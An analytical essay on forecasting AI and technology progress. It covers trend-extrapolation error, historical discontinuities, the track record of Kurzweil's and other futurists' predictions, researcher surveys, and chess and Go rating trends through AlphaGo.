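With K = 0.5, m = 5 and τ = 5, the bracket is 5 + 25/5 = 10, the variance is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, and its square root is 1.58. Because the logarithms are natural, a one-sigma error is a factor of e^1.58, or about 4.9, in either direction. If the central forecast is a score of 1,000 on a scale without a ceiling, the one-sigma range runs from about 200 to 4,900, and the actual score has roughly a one-in-three chance of falling outside it.

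| Years ahead | K = 0.1, 5 past changes | K = 0.5, 5 past changes | K = 0.5, 15 past changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 15 | 7.7 |

A longer history barely improves a forecast for next year, because most of the error comes from that year's random shock, but it greatly improves a forecast for ten years ahead. When a forecast extends further ahead than the data reach back, most of its error comes from estimating the trend.

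These factors assume that the forecaster knows K. Five yearly changes give a poor estimate of K. Allowing for this multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 when m is 5. The factor of 4.9 then becomes 9.4.

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts, starting from each past year in turn, using the five latest changes and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the number of years ahead at about the predicted rate, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as even the corrected formula implies, which would raise the factor in the example to about 24. This is probably because good and bad years tend to come in runs. The forecasts showed no clear bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, where there was much less data, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

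Faster-improving technologies were also more volatile, with K in the fit equal to about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. If K is about three quarters of the yearly gain, the formula gives an error of about 2.4 years' worth of progress in the five-year example, however fast the technology moves. Doubling the squared error, as the hindcasts suggest, raises this to 3.4 years. A forecaster in a fast field should therefore allow for a much larger factor of error in the predicted level than one in a slow field, but a similar number of years in the predicted date.

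There are two reasons to expect trend forecasts to do worse in RL. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. They chose which to drop using the full histories, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Their data are also costs, which can keep halving, whereas a random walk with upward drift would soon predict a success rate above 100%.

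### Measuring a jump

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that trend extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. How much this matters depends on how common breakthroughs are. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched for them in the history of technology and reported the results in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020).

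AI Impacts measures a jump, or *discontinuity*, in years of progress at the earlier rate:

(new value − last value) / past yearly gain − years since the last value.

In an example from AI Impacts, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new invention has now raised it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of more than ten years substantial and one of more than a hundred years large. The classification depends heavily on the past rate. If that rate had been 1.9 units a year, the same invention would have made a jump of just over 100 years, which counts as large.

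Many old records are too patchy for such precision, so AI Impacts also judged whether each jump was *robust*, meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the past trend. This judgment is subjective, but it excluded most of the large jumps.

| Kind of jump | Trends with at least one, out of 38 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Over ten years | 20 | 53% |
| Over a century | 15 | 39% |
| Over a century and robust | 12 | 32% |

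AI Impacts chose these trends because they looked likely to contain jumps, so the shares are rough upper bounds for similar technologies. The trends cover whole histories, some thousands of years long. Robust jumps of over a century's progress occurred about once per thousand years of trend, which would mean a 1% chance in any ten-year forecast. That figure is probably too low for a modern field, since the ancient periods have few data points and few inventors. Of all new data points, 1.4% made such a jump.

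*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes cases in which the size of a jump depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential fitted to the sizes of British warships. But warship sizes had been following a curve closer to a hyperbola, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that. The hyperbola went to infinity in the late 1860s, but nobody built a larger ship until about forty years after the *Great Eastern*.

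Other jumps happen when a technology crosses a threshold. In 1919 the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was about four times faster than the best liner, a gain equal to centuries of progress at the earlier rate. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this didn't speed up the crossing until one could fly the 1,600 or so miles. Grace thinks people could have foreseen a similar jump with intercontinental missiles, because a rocket needs enormous speed to travel that far. This suggests that forecasters can anticipate some jumps if they watch the right measures. Someone who followed a robot's partial scores as well as its success rate, for example, would be less surprised when it began to succeed. The best-known candidate for a jump in RL is AlphaGo, the program that beat leading Go players.

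Smaller bursts may be normal. M'Hamdi and Jeong examined 29 capabilities of electronic components in detail, counting any rise of more than about 26% in the best products as a substantial advance. They found that 78% of the spells of substantial advance lasted a single year, and that the first year supplied, on average, 79% of the gain over three years. Assuming that the gain from such a burst will repeat the next year would usually produce a forecast that is far too high, which is a good reason to average gains over several years.

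### Traps in the data

A forecaster who chooses the measure after seeing the results can easily find a smooth trend. If each of 20 possible measures has a one-in-ten chance of following a predicted curve by luck, the chance that at least one does is 88%, and a forecaster who reports only that one will look skilful. The choice of measure can also create or remove a jump. The transatlantic telegraph of 1858 was about 2,000 years ahead of the trend for sending a 140-character message. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for anything over about 1,400 words. Speed for short messages and speed for long ones are both reasonable measures, so the forecaster has to name one before seeing the result.

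Fitting a trend only to the record-setters is reasonable for a question about the best system in the world, but records also depend on how many people are trying. If scores follow a bell curve with a fixed average and a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten entries will typically be 15 points above average, the best of a hundred 25 points, and the best of a thousand 32. A growing field could therefore set new records for years without the typical entry improving. One lucky early record can also flatten the later slope. M'Hamdi and Jeong define the frontier as the top 1% of each year's records, which reduces the influence of single products. Even so, in the median capability fewer than 2% of products came within three quarters of the frontier, so a trend in the best product is a poor guide to what most buyers get.

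A saturated test, which the best systems have nearly mastered, makes progress look slower than it is. The usual remedy is a harder test, but the forecaster then has to join two scales. Costa compared seven AI systems that METR had measured on both the original and revised versions of its time-horizon test. A doubling on the original corresponded to a rise of about 2.3 times on the revised version. With only seven systems, the true figure could be anywhere from just over 2 to about 2.6, but a forecaster who simply joined the two series might mistake part of the change in the test for faster progress.

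Unrecorded growth in inputs is harder to correct for, because the missing numbers may not be public. A score may have doubled every year only because developers spent three times as much every year, and its growth will slow when the money runs short. In Costa's sample of 62 AI systems, 19 of the 27 closed ones had no published estimate of training compute, including every closed system from 2026. Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon, which is too few to separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms or a change in how METR ran the test.

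Armstrong and colleagues suggest a check that works even without numerical data, which is to imagine that history had gone a little differently and ask whether the trend would still have held. They think Moore's law does well on this check, since it's hard to find a plausible change that would have broken it while technological civilisation survived, except perhaps removing the free market. Trends in RL scores look more fragile. If a few companies had decided against spending billions on training, many of the recent scores would be missing or much lower, so anyone who extends the trend is also predicting that such companies will keep spending.

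## Dated predictions checked afterwards

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* has separate predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and volunteers have now checked those for 2009 and 2019. This is a useful test of Kurzweil's method because he published a large number of predictions in advance, good and bad together. (His forecast that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998 came from an earlier book, so neither count includes it.)

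### The predictions for 2009

Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers rated them as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. Of their ratings, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. For a second group, from the volunteering website Youtopia, the figures were 30% and 57%.

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) rated 147 of his own predictions. He judged 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and three wrong. By his count, 127 (86%) were right or nearly right.

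Much of the disagreement comes from loose wording. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he rated this correct because people carried phones in their pockets and wore small music players as pins. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* complains that most of his predictions have so many loopholes that they are nearly unfalsifiable. But some were testable, such as his prediction that people would create most text by dictating to speech-recognition software, which was false in 2009. Kurzweil admitted that dictation didn't account for most text, but still rated the prediction partly correct because a dictation app had become popular.

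### The predictions for 2019

Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* used 105 statements. Of the 46 people who volunteered to rate them, 34 returned a total of 3,078 judgements, and 24 of those rated every statement. Volunteers received the statements in random order and were instructed to judge whether each was true in 2019, ignoring any later effects of the pandemic. They also had to ignore how obvious a prediction was, so "people will breathe oxygen" would have counted as a success.

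The results were much worse than those for 2009. Karnofsky reports in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that 52% of the judgements rated a prediction flatly false, and that judgements on the false side outnumbered those on the true side by almost three to one.

These percentages count judgements, and a single prediction could receive both "true" and "false". Averaging the ratings for each statement makes the predictions look less accurate. With true as 1 and false as 5, only three of the 105 statements averaged below 1.5, while 32 averaged 4.5 or more. The volunteers agreed moderately well. The standard deviation of each statement's ratings averaged 0.97, where perfect agreement would give 0 and an even spread over all five answers would give 1.4. They were unanimous on just five statements, all of which they called false. Most of these concerned virtual reality or three-dimensional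 phone calls.

The volunteers came largely from LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI, and may not judge as the general public would. A larger problem is that some statements were bolder than others. The 2009 list included predictions that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got one of the two road predictions right. Many of the statements also depended on each other. If virtual reality is slow to arrive, every prediction about what people will do in it also fails, so 105 statements provide far fewer than 105 independent tests.

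Neither exercise compared the predictions with another forecaster's. Armstrong thought even 30% accuracy was well above chance because these weren't yes-or-no questions, but the chance rate is unknown. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* remembered reading the book at school and marking in the margins which predictions seemed right. Similar notes from a few dozen readers would have provided a baseline.

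### Which trends held

The overall scores mix predictions about the price of computing with predictions about what people would build and buy. Here are some of these predictions by subject.

| What Kurzweil was forecasting | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Price of computing | A $1,000 computer does about a trillion calculations per second by 2009 | Roughly true, using the peak speed of a graphics card |
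| Fastest computer | 20,000 trillion calculations per second by 2009 | Just over 1,000 trillion |
| Circuit materials | Carbon nanotubes are the main material by 2019 | False; silicon remained standard |
| Software | Neural networks and genetic algorithms are in wide use by 2019 | True of neural networks |
| Robots | Household robots are ubiquitous and reliable by 2019 | False, apart from simple machines such as robot vacuum cleaners |
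| Driving | Computers do most of the driving by 2019 | False |
| Interfaces | Phone calls routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eyes by 2019 | False; average rating 5.0 |
| Society | The human underclass is still an issue in 2019 | True; average rating 1.3, the best of all |

The predictions most closely tied to the price and speed of computing did fairly well. The fastest computer fell short of the predicted speed by a factor of almost 20, but Kurzweil pointed out that IBM was already building a machine of the required speed for 2012. That would make the prediction three years late, which is quite good for a forecast made a decade ahead.

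The table's closest examples to RL are robots and driving, where a system has to act in the physical world, and both predictions failed. Faster processors alone don't make a robot's hands reliable or a car safe among pedestrians. The price curve is even less useful for predicting whether people want to make phone calls through their glasses.

Another commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* argued in 2020 that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. Speech recognition and machine translation became good enough for ordinary use only a few years before 2019. Someone who extrapolated from the accuracy of 1999 methods would probably not have expected this, since the gains came largely from neural networks that needed far more computing power. Kurzweil's expectation that computing would become cheap led him to a better forecast than the trend in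 accuracy would have.

### Right, but early

Kurzweil's main defence is that a prediction can miss its date and still describe the future correctly. He has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. If that doesn't happen until 2033, he says, he will lose the bet, but his view of the future will have been "essentially correct", because his critics expected it to take much longer, perhaps centuries.

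That is fair if the argument is about whether machines will ever manage it, but it does little to help someone decide when to build a factory or train for a new career, and it makes the forecasts much harder to prove wrong. Kurzweil's record fits the impression that *Futurism's Track Record* reports from many old forecasts, that futurists have been much better than conventional opinion at judging what would become possible but often too optimistic about when.

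A forecaster who was always ten years early would be very useful, since anyone could add ten years to the dates. But Kurzweil might instead expect everything to happen twice as fast as it does. Counting from 1999, both explanations imply that his 2009 predictions would come true in 2019. His 2019 predictions would come true around 2029 if he is always ten years early, or around 2039 if everything takes twice as long as he expects. His lower score on the 2019 predictions slightly favours the explanation in which the delay grows, though those predictions may have been bolder.

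Scoring the 2019 list again in 2029 would therefore be informative, but a higher score alone would be only weak evidence for a constant ten-year delay. Most of the predictions will stay true once they come true, so the score should rise under almost any theory of technological progress. The size of the rise matters more. The case for a constant delay will be strong if nearly everything on the list has happened by 2029, and weak if household robots and convincing virtual touch are still missing. The assessors should also ask why each prediction came true. For example, Kurzweil expected most teaching to be remote by 2019, and much of it became remote in 2020 because of the pandemic.

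### Other futurists

Karnofsky wanted to know how well thoughtful people predict technology decades ahead, so he asked the consultancy Arb Research to score the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers, counting only predictions at least 30 years ahead. Excluding ambiguous cases, Isaac Asimov got 44% right, Arthur C. Clarke 47% and Robert Heinlein 32%. On the same basis, Kurzweil got about 48% of his predictions for 2009 right and a little over 25% of those for 2019.

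The comparison is unfavorable to Kurzweil, who was predicting only 10 and 20 years ahead, but his predictions may have been harder. Arb Research rated the difficulty of each of the writers' predictions, from things already generally known to things with no trend to go on. On the difficult ones, Asimov got 48% right, while Heinlein got only one of 17. Nobody has rated Kurzweil's predictions this way. Karnofsky calls Kurzweil's record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine", with some notable hits, and adds that Kurzweil will look prescient but early if advanced AI does transform the world this century.

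Kurzweil's score is much lower if every part of a prediction must be true as written. Only 4 of the 59 on Wikipedia's list of his predictions pass, or 7%. By the same standard, the futurist Patrick Dixon scores 10% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Predictions with several parts are less likely to pass under this standard. A prediction that joins two independent claims, each 70% likely, has only a 49% chance of passing, and Kurzweil often combined claims. But most of his few successes on this list were also unremarkable, such as the prediction that there would be no global economic collapse, and owed little to accelerating returns.

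In 2004 the software engineer Steve Yegge made nine predictions about his own industry, mostly for the next five to ten years, and about half were right under strict scoring. His example suggests that detailed knowledge helps, although he is a biased choice because he already had a reputation for good predictions. Futurists with one big idea did worse, often because they knew too little about the subjects they applied it to. Dixon, for instance, correctly saw that phone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005. But lower prices didn't make people need more lines, and they bought mobile phones instead.

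Kurzweil sometimes extrapolated from a trend he had measured wrongly. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year every year. The actual gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up.

### Asking the researchers

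An alternative to extending a trend is to ask researchers for their forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 contacted, 352 replied. The survey covered 32 milestones, and at least 24 people answered on each, giving three combinations of year and probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The group's forecast was the year when this average reached 50%.

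Several of the milestones involved games or robots.

| Task for an AI system | Year with a 50% chance, as seen in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time | 2022 | AlphaStar beat professional players in matches shown in 2019, though not under the survey's exact conditions |
| Beat professional game testers at all Atari games | 2025 | Agent57 passed the human reference score in all 57 standard games in 2020 |
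| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not achieved by then |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km in a two-legged robot body | 2028 | Date not yet reached; humanoid robots have already run public races |

The Atari milestone came about five years early, StarCraft was also early if one ignores the conditions, and laundry was late. This is roughly what one would expect, since practice is much easier to get in simulation than on a physical robot, but four tasks are too few to establish the pattern. The laundry date was not necessarily a bad forecast either, since well-calibrated researchers should see about half their milestones arrive after the 50% date.

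The 2023 survey's definition of *feasible* makes its predictions harder to score. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year, whether or not any lab chose to try. The lack of a demonstration therefore doesn't prove that a task was infeasible. For example, a wealthy lab might have been able to build a fast laundry-folding robot in 2022 if it had made that a priority, although that seems unlikely.

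Researchers' predicted dates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the 2016 survey with similar ones from 2022 and 2023. In all three, some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others answered a similar-sounding question about when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

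| Survey | Respondents | 50% date for every task | 50% date for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | about 700 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2023 the answers were 69 years apart. The form of the question also mattered. People who named the year when the chance would reach 50% put machines that could do every task 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put them 34 years away. Grace and colleagues averaged the two versions because nobody knows which is more accurate. In 2016, respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected such machines in 30 years, while those who had done so in North America expected them in 74.

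The forecast date for machines that can do every task barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but Grace and colleagues found that this had little effect on the answers. The dates for specific tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and on average they moved one year earlier.

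Surveys are not entirely independent of trend extrapolation, because researchers have watched the same trends as everyone else. In 2016, 67% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers than in the first, and only 10% said it had been slower. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade if various inputs had been halved. Respondents thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress the most, which is close to Kurzweil's view. But they also gave substantial weight to data, funding, algorithms and the number of researchers, which charts of computing prices don't show.

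## Chess and Go ratings over decades

Chess gave Kurzweil one of his best forecasts. In a book that came out before *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he started from a machine with a rating of 2,359 in 1988, about 440 points below the world champion, and reckoned that machines were gaining 45 points a year. At that rate the gap would close in

440 / 45 ≈ 9.8 years,

or around the end of 1997. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. Go programs were improving steadily too, but forecasts of when one would beat the best players ranged from four years to 32. People still disagree about whether AlphaGo, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, broke the trend.

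### Two dates for beating the champion

Kurzweil's calculation would have worked with a less exact estimate of the yearly gain. A gain of 40 points a year puts the date in 1999, and 50 puts it in late 1996. The rate had also held for a long time. Moravec's *ROBOT* (1998) charts a rise from 800 points in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, about 46 a year, though the sources for his early ratings are unclear.

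Moravec also estimated that chess machines reached the champion's level with about 3% of a human brain's processing power. A forecaster who assumed that the hardware had to match the brain would have allowed for five more doublings and predicted a date several years too late. Moravec's explanation is that Kasparov could plausibly apply his brainpower to chess with only 3% efficiency. But Moravec chose that figure to fit the result, so it couldn't have helped anyone predict the match.

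Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ to 2½, which is weak evidence that it was the stronger player. A machine rated 100 points below the champion would still win a six-game match about one time in ten if they drew a little under half their games. IBM also had two tries, since an earlier version had lost to Kasparov in 1996. A machine can therefore win its first match a year or two before it is stronger than the champion.

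AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses a stricter test, whether the best program's rating had passed the best human rating. On the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, this happened in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902, above Kasparov's record of 2,851. By this test, Kurzweil was about eight years too early.

Most of the delay probably comes from hardware. Deep Blue was a supercomputer with special chess chips, while the Swedish association runs its programs on standard computers. If ratings on its list rose by about 50 points a year, the leader in 1988 would have been at about 2,000, some 350 points below Kurzweil's machine. At 45 points a year, closing that gap takes nearly eight years. The two scales may also differ slightly, because the Swedish ratings come from programs playing each other. Kurzweil estimated the rate well, but his date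 was right only for the best machine available.

### Hardware and software in chess

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* follows the top computer chess rating on the Swedish list from 1984 to 2018 and finds no jump equal to ten or more years of progress. The one notable jump, in 2008, equaled four years of progress. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) puts the gain between 1985 and 2007 at 50 points a year, and at that rate the 2008 jump was about 200 points.

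Much of the 2008 jump came from a change in test hardware. The Swedish association moved to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, and the average program gained 120 points. Deep Rybka 3, a much stronger program, took the lead at the same time. Ratings also jumped on other lists that kept their old hardware, so software did improve, but by less than the Swedish list suggests.

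The top Swedish rating then hardly moved for about four years. By July 2020 it had reached 3,558, an average gain of 47 points a year since 2006, which is very close to the rate Kurzweil used for 1988. Extrapolating from the flat years alone would have predicted little of the later rise.

These gains are difficult to divide between hardware and software. In tests in the 1970s, the program Belle gained about 200 points for each extra level of search depth, and each level needs roughly six times the speed. That works out to 77 points per doubling of speed, although stronger programs gained less. Chess programmers' rule of thumb was 60 points per doubling, and ratings from the 2008 hardware change suggest between 0 and 30. If computers double in speed every two years, these figures imply that hardware accounts for between none and about three quarters of a 50-point annual gain. Grace settles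 on about half but warns that the estimates are very noisy.

Thompson and colleagues seem to attribute a larger share of the gains to hardware. In their data, differences in compute account for 88% of the variation in ratings among 31 chess programs and 49% among 104 Go programs. But these shares may include gains from algorithms that improved alongside compute. They reply that engineers run experiments to find out what extra compute does. These experiments are good evidence that it helps, but they don't settle how much of the historical gain came from it.

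Comparing programs on equal hardware avoids this problem. On a different rating list, the best program of 2013 was rated 256 points higher than the best program of early 2006 on the same number of processors, so software alone added an average of about 37 points a year. Almost all of that gain came in one burst, though, so the rate may not be typical of earlier decades.

Individual programs' ratings also differed widely from the lines that Thompson and colleagues fitted to compute, typically by 180 points in chess and 396 in Go. Chess programs gained 37.6 points a year and Go programs 84, so the typical error in both games equals nearly five years of progress. A forecaster who knew exactly how much compute a new program would use could still be badly wrong about its strength.

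### Learned evaluation

Until 2017 the leading chess programs relied very little on RL. Programmers wrote the formulas that scored each position, for example by assigning points to each piece. The programs' ratings are good evidence about how game programs improve, but only indirect evidence about RL.

DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in December 2017, learned to evaluate positions through self-play, starting with only the rules. It used more computation to judge each position and less to search deeply. AI Impacts estimated AlphaZero's rating from a small chart at just under 3,500. A straight line between the Swedish ratings of 2006 and 2020 passes through about 3,420 in 2017, so AlphaZero was less than two years ahead of the line. The comparison is rough because the ratings come from different tests and DeepMind used much more powerful hardware, but I see no sign of a large jump.

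In 2020 the developers of Stockfish, then the strongest conventional program, added a small neural network to evaluate positions and kept the fast search. The first networks learned mainly from scores produced by Stockfish's own search, so the evaluation was learned, but not through RL in the usual sense. By July 2021 Stockfish had a rating of 3,547, which was 665 points above the highest rating any person has reached. That rating comes from a different list than the Swedish one, so we can't measure how much the network added by comparing it with the rating of the Swedish list's leader in 2020.

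### Measuring Go in stones

Go players even out a game by letting the weaker player start with extra stones on the board. One amateur rank is worth about one stone. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upwards, and professionals have a separate dan scale with much smaller steps. Grace estimates that programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades, and that hardware accounted for roughly half of the improvement. The early figures are partly guesswork, because few programs played in human tournaments.

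The website computer-go.info lists public matches between people and programs. These are some of the games against professionals.

| Date | Professional | Program | Program's extra stones | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | Catalin Taranu | MoGoTW | 7 | Program |
| November 2010 | Kaori Aoba | Zen | 6 | Program |
| March 2012 | Masaki Takemiya | Zen | 4 | Program |
| March 2014 | Norimoto Yoda | Crazy Stone | 4 | Program |
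| March 2015 | Chikun Cho | Crazy Stone | 3 | Professional |
| October 2015 | Fan Hui | AlphaGo | None | Program, 5–0 |
| November 2015 | Lian Xiao | DolBaram | 5 | Professional |
| March 2016 | Lee Sedol | AlphaGo | None | Program, 4–1 |
| May 2017 | Ke Jie | AlphaGo | None | Program, 3–0 |

In March 2012, when Zen needed four handicap stones, a forecaster who expected programs to improve by one stone a year would have correctly predicted an even match in 2016. But programs still needed about four stones in early 2015, so the same method would then have predicted 2019, a less accurate forecast despite about three more years of data.

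*A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, a companion page on computer-go.info, gives a reason to doubt that progress can be divided in fixed shares between hardware and software. From about 2000 to 2006, faster processors did little for Go programs because the search methods that worked in chess couldn't make good use of them in Go. In 2006 programmers introduced a form of *Monte Carlo tree search*, in which the program plays out many partly random games from the current position and concentrates on the moves that win most often. More processors allowed the program to play out more games, so added computing power improved its play again. The new algorithm therefore raised ratings directly and also increased the gains from better hardware.

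The Go program Zen rose from 1 dan in 2009 to 5 dan in 2012 on KGS, an online Go server, according to a blog post by Chris Ball that Leitl (2012) passed on to a mailing list in *Zen19 is now at 5-dan in Go*. In the forum thread *Computers reach 6d on KGS*, 22 of 27 voters expected a program to hold 7 dan by early 2014. Zen reached 7 dan only briefly, in January 2016. The voters were probably extrapolating from the previous few years, when the new search method was still producing rapid gains.

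Ball also reports that in 1997 the researcher John Tromp, a strong amateur Go player, bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a match before 2011. He won the bet in December 2010 by beating Many Faces of Go 4–0, but lost 3–1 to Zen in January 2012. His 13-year forecast was impressive, although he was lucky to face Many Faces of Go in 2010, since Zen was already the stronger program.

### Forecasts from four to 32 years

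In August 2008 the program MoGo, running on a supercomputer, beat the professional Myungwan Kim with nine extra stones. Kim thought eight would make a hard game. In *How long until a computer beats a pro*, Hearn estimated how much MoGo would improve from Moore's law alone. A programmer had told him that doubling MoGo's computing power let it beat the previous version 63% of the time, an improvement of about half a stone. One stone would therefore take two doublings, or four years, and eight stones 32 years.

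Hearn's calculation gives a date around 2040. Extrapolating the historical rate of one stone a year from the same eight-stone handicap gives 2016. Hearn knew his calculation left out better algorithms, but he thought they might shorten the wait by only a decade. His intuitive guess of ten years was much closer than his calculation.

Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, collected several other forecasts on the eve of the Lee Sedol match.

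| Forecaster | When | Forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshi Yamashita, author of the Go program Aya | 2011 | Four years, by extending past playing strength | 2015 |
| Rémi Coulom, author of Crazy Stone | 2014 | Perhaps ten years | 2024 |
| Michael Bowling, whose team essentially solved a form of two-player poker | Early 2015 | Five years at most | 2020 or earlier |

Yamashita's forecast matches the year AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion. It was a year early for the win over Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, prefers 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked Ke Jie, which would make the forecast two years early. The forecast was good by any of these standards. Coulom's guess was about eight years too long, even though he had just watched his program beat a top professional with a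 four-stone handicap. He had also told his interviewer that he disliked making predictions. Bowling gave only an upper limit, which was correct.

Yamashita's forecast is weak evidence for trend extrapolation over expert judgement. Nobody had polled the experts systematically, and people remember the forecast partly because it came true. Brundage adds that progress slowed after 2011, so Yamashita would probably have predicted a later date if he had repeated the exercise in early 2015. His original forecast was right because faster progress afterwards nearly offset the slowdown.

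### How large a jump AlphaGo made

AlphaGo added two neural networks to Monte Carlo tree search. A *policy network* picks out promising moves, and a *value network* estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind first trained a policy network to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from games on KGS. It then trained a copy further by RL in games against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The improved copy beat the original more than 80% of the time, and DeepMind used games it generated to train the value network.

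*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) rated AlphaGo against its rivals at about five seconds a move. Crazy Stone scored 1,929 and Zen 1,888. AlphaGo scored 2,890 on a single machine, and the larger version that played Fan Hui scored 3,140. The two versions were 961 and 1,211 points above Crazy Stone, the best earlier program.

Whether this lead counts as a substantial jump, meaning more than ten years of earlier progress, depends on how we convert rating points to years. Dividing the lead by the 84 points a year that Thompson and colleagues found gives 11 to 14 years. But they converted ranks to ratings on the European Go Federation's scale, where one rank is about 100 points. One rank is about 230 points on DeepMind's scale, so the lead was 4.2 to 5.3 stones, or roughly four or five years at one stone a year. I think four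 or five years is right. AlphaGo also won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone while giving it four extra stones, which fits a lead of that size.

A jump equal to five years of progress is still a large error in a short-term forecast. Progress also did not return to the old trend after the jump. Thompson and colleagues give the program's 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, a rating of 5,135, compared with 3,800 for the best human player. If that is on roughly the same scale as DeepMind's earlier ratings, the program gained nearly 2,000 points in two years.

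### Adjusting for hardware, data and people

Brundage argues that much of the surprise about AlphaGo disappears once you account for the resources DeepMind put into it. Silver and colleagues had tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware, giving it two seconds per move.

| Program | Processors | Graphics chips | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone, for comparison | 32 | None | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
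| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo, version that played Fan Hui | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo, largest version | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

With one graphics chip, AlphaGo was 252 rating points, or about one stone, ahead of Crazy Stone. Brundage thinks the newest version of Zen might have matched this version of AlphaGo. He concludes that the improvement on equal hardware was much smaller than in the headline comparison.

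The next row of the table weakens this argument. Adding a second graphics chip gained 557 points and put AlphaGo about three and a half stones ahead of Crazy Stone, while going from 8 chips to 280 gained only 278 points. One chip was evidently a bottleneck for the networks, and a second was a small addition. The enormous cluster mattered for beating a professional in 2015, but AlphaGo was far ahead of other programs without it.

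Those programs couldn't have reached the same strength just by adding hardware, either. When Silver and colleagues removed both networks, leaving a simpler guide to moves, the rating on the same machine fell from 2,890 to 1,457, with the graphics chips now unused. As with tree search in 2006, how much the hardware helped depended on the algorithm. Training also took about a month in total on 50 graphics chips, or roughly four years on one.

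Brundage's point about people is stronger. Individuals, pairs and university groups had written most earlier Go programs, while DeepMind had a team of 15 to 20, including experts in computer Go. Facebook had one or two people on darkforest, a neural-network program that had recently gained two or three ranks in a few months. Other programs were therefore starting to improve faster anyway, and the ratings DeepMind used for comparison were slightly out of date.

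Brundage also suggested that AlphaGo might owe a lot to human games. DeepMind tested this in 2017 by training a version through self-play alone, which won 89 of 100 games against the version that had defeated Ke Jie. The method therefore didn't depend on human games, though they had been a useful shortcut.

These adjustments explain the jump better than they would have predicted it, because a forecaster in 2014 would have had to guess that a large company was about to put a big team and a lot of computing into Go. Such a guess was possible, since Brundage reports that a gathering of game-AI experts about a year before the victory agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress. They could have given two dates, one with such an effort and one without, which would have been more useful than a single trend line through the old ratings.

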